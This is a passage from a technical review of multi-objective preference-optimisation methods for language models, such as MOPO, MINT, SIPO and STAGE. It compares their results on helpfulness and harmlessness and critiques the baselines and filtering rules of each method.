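Training lasts 10,000 steps, so the floors change about 20 times. Even if the score dropped to its floor every time, the total loss would be only about 1 per cent. An earlier model has already reached each floor, so the floors are unlikely to be impossible to meet. But the rule protects whatever level the model already has. If the starting model complies with half of all dangerous requests, a floor set this way would let it keep doing so. A developer with a fixed safety standard has to set the floor by hand.

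The pessimistic estimate guards against errors from limited data. It is the lowest score possible if the mix of responses differs from the data by a KL divergence of up to 0.15. For a model that is still identical to its reference, an observed win rate of 80 per cent counts as only about 56 per cent.

However, the printed formula for the practical algorithm lacks a minus sign, which turns the pessimistic estimate into an optimistic one. The same 80 per cent would then count as 98. A model that had not changed would appear far above its floor, λ would fall to zero, and the floor would have no effect. If the code contains the same error, the published results were produced without working floors.

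### MOPO's results against other methods

Agnihotri and colleagues trained five small models on two tasks, answering users' requests and summarising forum posts. The table shows normalised rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, averaged over five runs. PARM uses one reward model for all the objectives and takes the user's weights as an input. "Agreeing pairs" means ordinary DPO on only the pairs where the same response is better on both objectives.

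| Starting model | MODPO | PARM | Agreeing pairs | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.51 |

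MOPO beat MODPO on both objectives for every model, here and on three other pairs of objectives. Its lead over PARM was smaller and less consistent. With Zephyr-7B and three objectives (helpfulness, humour and harmlessness), MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, compared with 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23 for PARM and 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08 for MODPO.

The consistency is impressive, but the size of the lead over MODPO is open to doubt. The training settings list a reinforcement-learning step for MODPO, which the method of Zhou and colleagues does not have, so the baseline may be a different method. MOPO also replaces its reference model every 500 steps, which lets it move further from the starting model than a method with a fixed reference. A fairer test would set the MODPO weight to match MOPO's harmlessness and compare helpfulness at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The evaluation also limited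 answers to 64 tokens, which left little room for the runaway answers that distorted other sweeps.

Another experiment applied limits to the length of answers. The average length stayed within the required range every time, and helpfulness improved. Limits are useful here because a developer can state a word limit much more easily than a weight on concision.

### MINT ranks responses by their weakest objective

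*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) leaves the DPO loss unchanged and chooses the pairs differently. For each turn in a conversation, a model writes eight candidate replies, and a frozen Llama-3.1-8B model scores each one from 0 to 1 on two objectives. MINT ranks the candidates by the lower of their two scores, then takes the top one as the preferred response and the bottom one as the rejected response. The higher total breaks ties. If the chosen pair's lower scores differ by less than 0.25, MINT discards the turn.

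Suppose a distressed user has lost a job and four replies get the following invented scores for practical help and emotional warmth.

| Reply | Practical help | Warmth | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: kind words only | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B: sympathy and one useful step | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C: a curt action plan | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D: a vague reply | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

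Ranking by the average, or equivalently by the sum, makes A the preferred response and D the rejected one, so the model learns that warmth can make up for a lack of help. Ranking by the minimum makes B preferred and C rejected. B is worse than C on practical help, so MINT still trains on conflicting pairs, but a fixed rule determines which response is preferred.

The minimum is one end of a family of averages. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two scores, belongs to the same family but penalises a low score less. It also picks B over C here, but it ranks A (0.45) above D (0.35), whereas the minimum ranks D above A. A developer who thinks great warmth should count for something could use the geometric mean. Tu and colleagues describe the whole family but test only the minimum.

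They trained a Llama model on emotional-support conversations and a Gemma model on price negotiations, where the objectives were a good deal for the seller and a warm tone. The next table gives average scores for single replies in held-out conversations. Each MINT model started from the model in the row above it.

| Model | Average minimum | Average gap between objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, fine-tuned only | 0.37 | 0.26 |
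| Emotional support, MINT | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negotiation, base model | 0.583 | 0.177 |
| Negotiation, MINT | 0.657 | 0.135 |

In emotional support, the score for practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the score for warmth rose from 0.47 to 0.71. The gains were less durable over whole conversations with a simulated partner. Over ten turns of emotional support, MINT's average minimum was 0.292, above the fine-tuned model's 0.147 but below the original base model's 0.315. In negotiation, MINT's advantage shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the reference model is.

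These results do not show that the minimum is better than the sum, because the study has no model trained on pairs ranked by the sum. Picking the best and worst of eight replies by almost any sensible score might have improved both objectives. The researchers stored all the candidates and their scores, so the missing comparison would take only one more DPO run per task. The same judge chose the training pairs and scored the results, so its preference for MINT's replies over those of human supporters is weak evidence.

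Related work with reinforcement learning gives some support for emphasising weak objectives. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) replaces the average of up to 17 rewards with a soft minimum, which is roughly the average minus a penalty for variation between the rewards. Averaged over five seeds, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 on the medical benchmark HealthBench with this method and 0.207 with GDPO, an existing method for multiple rewards.

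The minimum avoids an explicit weight but depends heavily on how the judge scores. If the judge marked warmth 0.4 lower for every reply, A's minimum would still be 0.20, but B's would fall to 0.15, and MINT would rank A above B. A sum would not change their order, because both replies lose the same amount. Both methods are sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but the minimum is also sensitive to their zero point.

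Using the minimum score could make the model less safe. If helpfulness scores range from 0.2 to 0.6 and harmlessness scores from 0.7 to 1, the minimum is always the helpfulness score, so harmlessness affects only ties. The scoring instructions can also reintroduce ordinary weights. For example, MINT's judge computes warmth in emotional support as 40 per cent validating the user's feelings, 30 per cent tone and 30 per cent timing.

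### SIPO creates responses that are better on both objectives

When two objectives disagree about a pair, a third response may be better than both. Li and colleagues use this idea in SIPO, a method in which the model writes the third response itself:

1. Train one DPO model for each objective.
2. Generate new responses to prompts with conflicting pairs, mixing the models' predictions at several weights. This way of generating text is called MOD.
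3. Have the models review each response and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if the models' implicit rewards rate it above both originals on every objective.
5. Pair it with each of the originals, always as the preferred response, and train the models again with DPO and an extra term that raises the probability of the new response.

On BeaverTails, 2,500 conflicting pairs gave 2,102 new responses, and on HelpSteer, 582 pairs gave 369 responses. SIPO had a better Pareto front than MODPO, loss weighting and DPO soups on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the reported average gains were 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. Some of this advantage comes from MOD, which SIPO uses to produce its final answers. MOD alone beat the other three methods, and SIPO improved on MOD.

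Skipping the filter in step 4 hurt more than skipping the rewriting in step 3. Training again on the original conflicting pairs gave the worst front of the alternatives tested. SIPO also brought no improvement when Li and colleagues applied it to non-conflicting pairs, which suggests its benefit comes from resolving conflicts and not just from extra training.

The filter is far from reliable, though. Separate Beaver evaluators scored the new BeaverTails responses as much less harmful than the originals, but about 0.4 points less helpful than the originals preferred for helpfulness. So on average they were not better on both objectives, although training labelled them as if they were. Such a mistake could be worse than an ordinary conflict, because no label favours the other response to counteract it. On HelpSteer, the new responses did score higher on both correctness and verbosity.

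SIPO still needs a weight, which users set when the models generate answers, but it improves the results available at each weight. It cannot resolve every conflict. For example, no response is both more helpful to someone making methamphetamine than an accurate recipe and safer than a refusal.

### Keeping only the pairs on which objectives agree

A simpler option is to discard pairs on which the objectives conflict. *STAGE* (2026) describes reward consistency sampling, which keeps a pair only if the preferred response scores at least as high as the other on every objective. Ordinary DPO can then train on the remaining pairs without a weight.

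The number of usable pairs can shrink quickly as developers add objectives. When *STAGE* applied the strict rule to 15 objectives, with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, fewer than 2,000 training examples remained. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so there were 2.4 million possible pairs in total. If the objectives were independent and had no ties, only about 150 pairs would remain. Real objectives overlap, so fewer pairs are lost. In HelpSteer, Li and colleagues found conflicts in 12 per cent of pairs with three objectives and 18 per cent with five.

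In the MOPO experiments, with only helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives, training on agreeing pairs scored lower than MODPO on both for three of the five models. With three objectives, it scored higher than MODPO on all three for every model, though the same doubts about the MODPO baseline apply. MOPO did better than training on agreeing pairs in both settings.

The more basic problem is that the filter removes the pairs in which the objectives conflict. A methamphetamine recipe is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the filter discards the pair. The model may still learn to prefer a clear refusal to a rude one, and an accurate bread recipe to a wrong one, but no remaining pair shows that it should refuse the dangerous request. Whether it refuses then depends on the reference model and on how it generalises from other examples, so the developer does not control the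 most important trade-off.

The method of Vu and colleagues favours labels that are likely to contradict the model's current preference, whether or not the objectives agree, so it keeps informative conflicts between objectives.

Filters can also discard more than they need to. *GPDPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, recovers comparisons from responses that a conflict filter has removed. Suppose a group of responses averages 0.5 on both objectives, and two of them score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). A filter that compares each response with the group average would drop both, because each is above average on one objective and below average on the other. But the first is better than the second on both objectives, so comparing them directly gives a clear label. A recipe and a refusal give no such label, because neither is better on both objectives, so someone still has to decide which should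 be preferred.
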